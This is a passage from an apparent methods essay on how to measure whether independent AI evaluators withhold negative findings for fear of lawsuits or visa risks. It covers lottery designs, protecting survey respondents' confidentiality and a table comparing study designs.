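People answering a vignette risk nothing by saying they would publish, and some may exaggerate their caution to make a political point. Vignettes are therefore better for ranking threats than for measuring how many findings are withheld.

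A funder could test the effect of legal risk by protecting randomly chosen testers, which would be ethical in a way that threatening them at random would not. Suppose 400 testers applied for free legal advice and insurance against lawsuits, and a lottery chose half of them to receive both. If 20% of the winners and 10% of the losers then published a negative finding about a named developer, that would be good evidence that legal risk had deterred testers from publishing. Some of the difference might come from the advice, if lawyers helped testers design legally safer projects. The lottery also wouldn't measure the effect of visa risks, which insurance cannot protect against.

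### Protecting the people who answer

A survey about withheld findings would create records that companies and governments might want. OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics for private messages, and a company accused of hiding dangers could ask for evidence that outsiders also knew about those dangers. Researchers in the United States have no general legal right to keep their interviews confidential.

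Two decisions by a federal appeals court in Boston show how uncertain the protection is. In 1998 it refused to make two business professors hand over interviews with staff of the software company Netscape, which Microsoft wanted for its defence in an antitrust case. In 2012 it refused to let researchers block a subpoena for interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army, which British police wanted for a murder investigation. The researchers had promised to keep those interviews secret until the interviewees died. Courts may therefore uphold a promise of confidentiality against a company in a civil case but not against prosecutors.

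An NIH Certificate of Confidentiality gives stronger protection against court orders. NIH-funded studies get one automatically, and other studies can apply if they concern health. A survey about chatbots and self-harm might qualify, but one about hacking probably would not. Noncitizens who fear the US government may also hesitate to rely on a certificate it issued.

The organisers should not record names, email addresses, internet addresses or exact times, because they cannot hand over data they never collected. They should also ask about types of finding rather than details. This protects people who have signed confidentiality agreements, and it spares the organisers from learning about a dangerous flaw that they might feel obliged to report. If they need to delete any records, they should set the date in advance, because destroying records after a lawsuit becomes likely can be illegal.

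Survey answers can identify people even without names. Five regions, four types of employer, six research subjects and three levels of seniority make 360 combinations. In a survey of 300 people, many respondents would be the only person with their combination. The organisers should use broader categories and publish no figure based on only a few people.

Someone still has to check that respondents are AI researchers and stop them from answering twice. One organisation could send each person a random single-use code while another collected the answers, so that neither held both names and answers. A court could order both to cooperate, so they should destroy the list linking names to codes as soon as the survey closes. Some people will distrust any code, as the organisers of the 2018 survey of federal scientists found.

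The design of the questions can also protect respondents. Randomised response makes a single "yes" ambiguous even if someone obtains the full data. People responding to a vignette don't have to admit anything about a real finding, so the most exposed people may be more willing to take part in a vignette experiment than in a survey about their own past.

### What each design would catch

| Design | What it could catch | What it would miss |
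|---|---|---|
| Register or funder's list | Finished findings that never appear, and results softened in print | Work abandoned before a proposal, and testers who stay off the list |
| Study of published papers | A large fall in negative findings among exposed authors | Small effects, and the reason for any fall |
| Visa policy as an on-off test | Finished papers that appear once the threat is suspended | Lasting changes of topic or career, and continued fear that the policy will return |
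| Vignette experiment | Which threats deter people most, and whether a safe harbor would help | How people behave when the threat is real |
| Lottery for legal protection | The effect of legal risk on actual publication | Visa and funding threats, and people too cautious to apply |
| Confidential survey, with or without disguised questions | Motives, and findings that people remember withholding | People who do not reply, and decisions they have forgotten or never noticed |

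A funder's list is the most practical place to start because it provides both the number of completed studies and the sample for a confidential survey. If the 200 evaluations in the earlier example had produced 60 negative findings and 25 of these had never been published, the funder would know how many authors to ask and how many had not replied. With only 25 cases, the answers would give a rough idea of how often fear was the reason and help the funder decide whether a study of thousands of papers was worth the expense.
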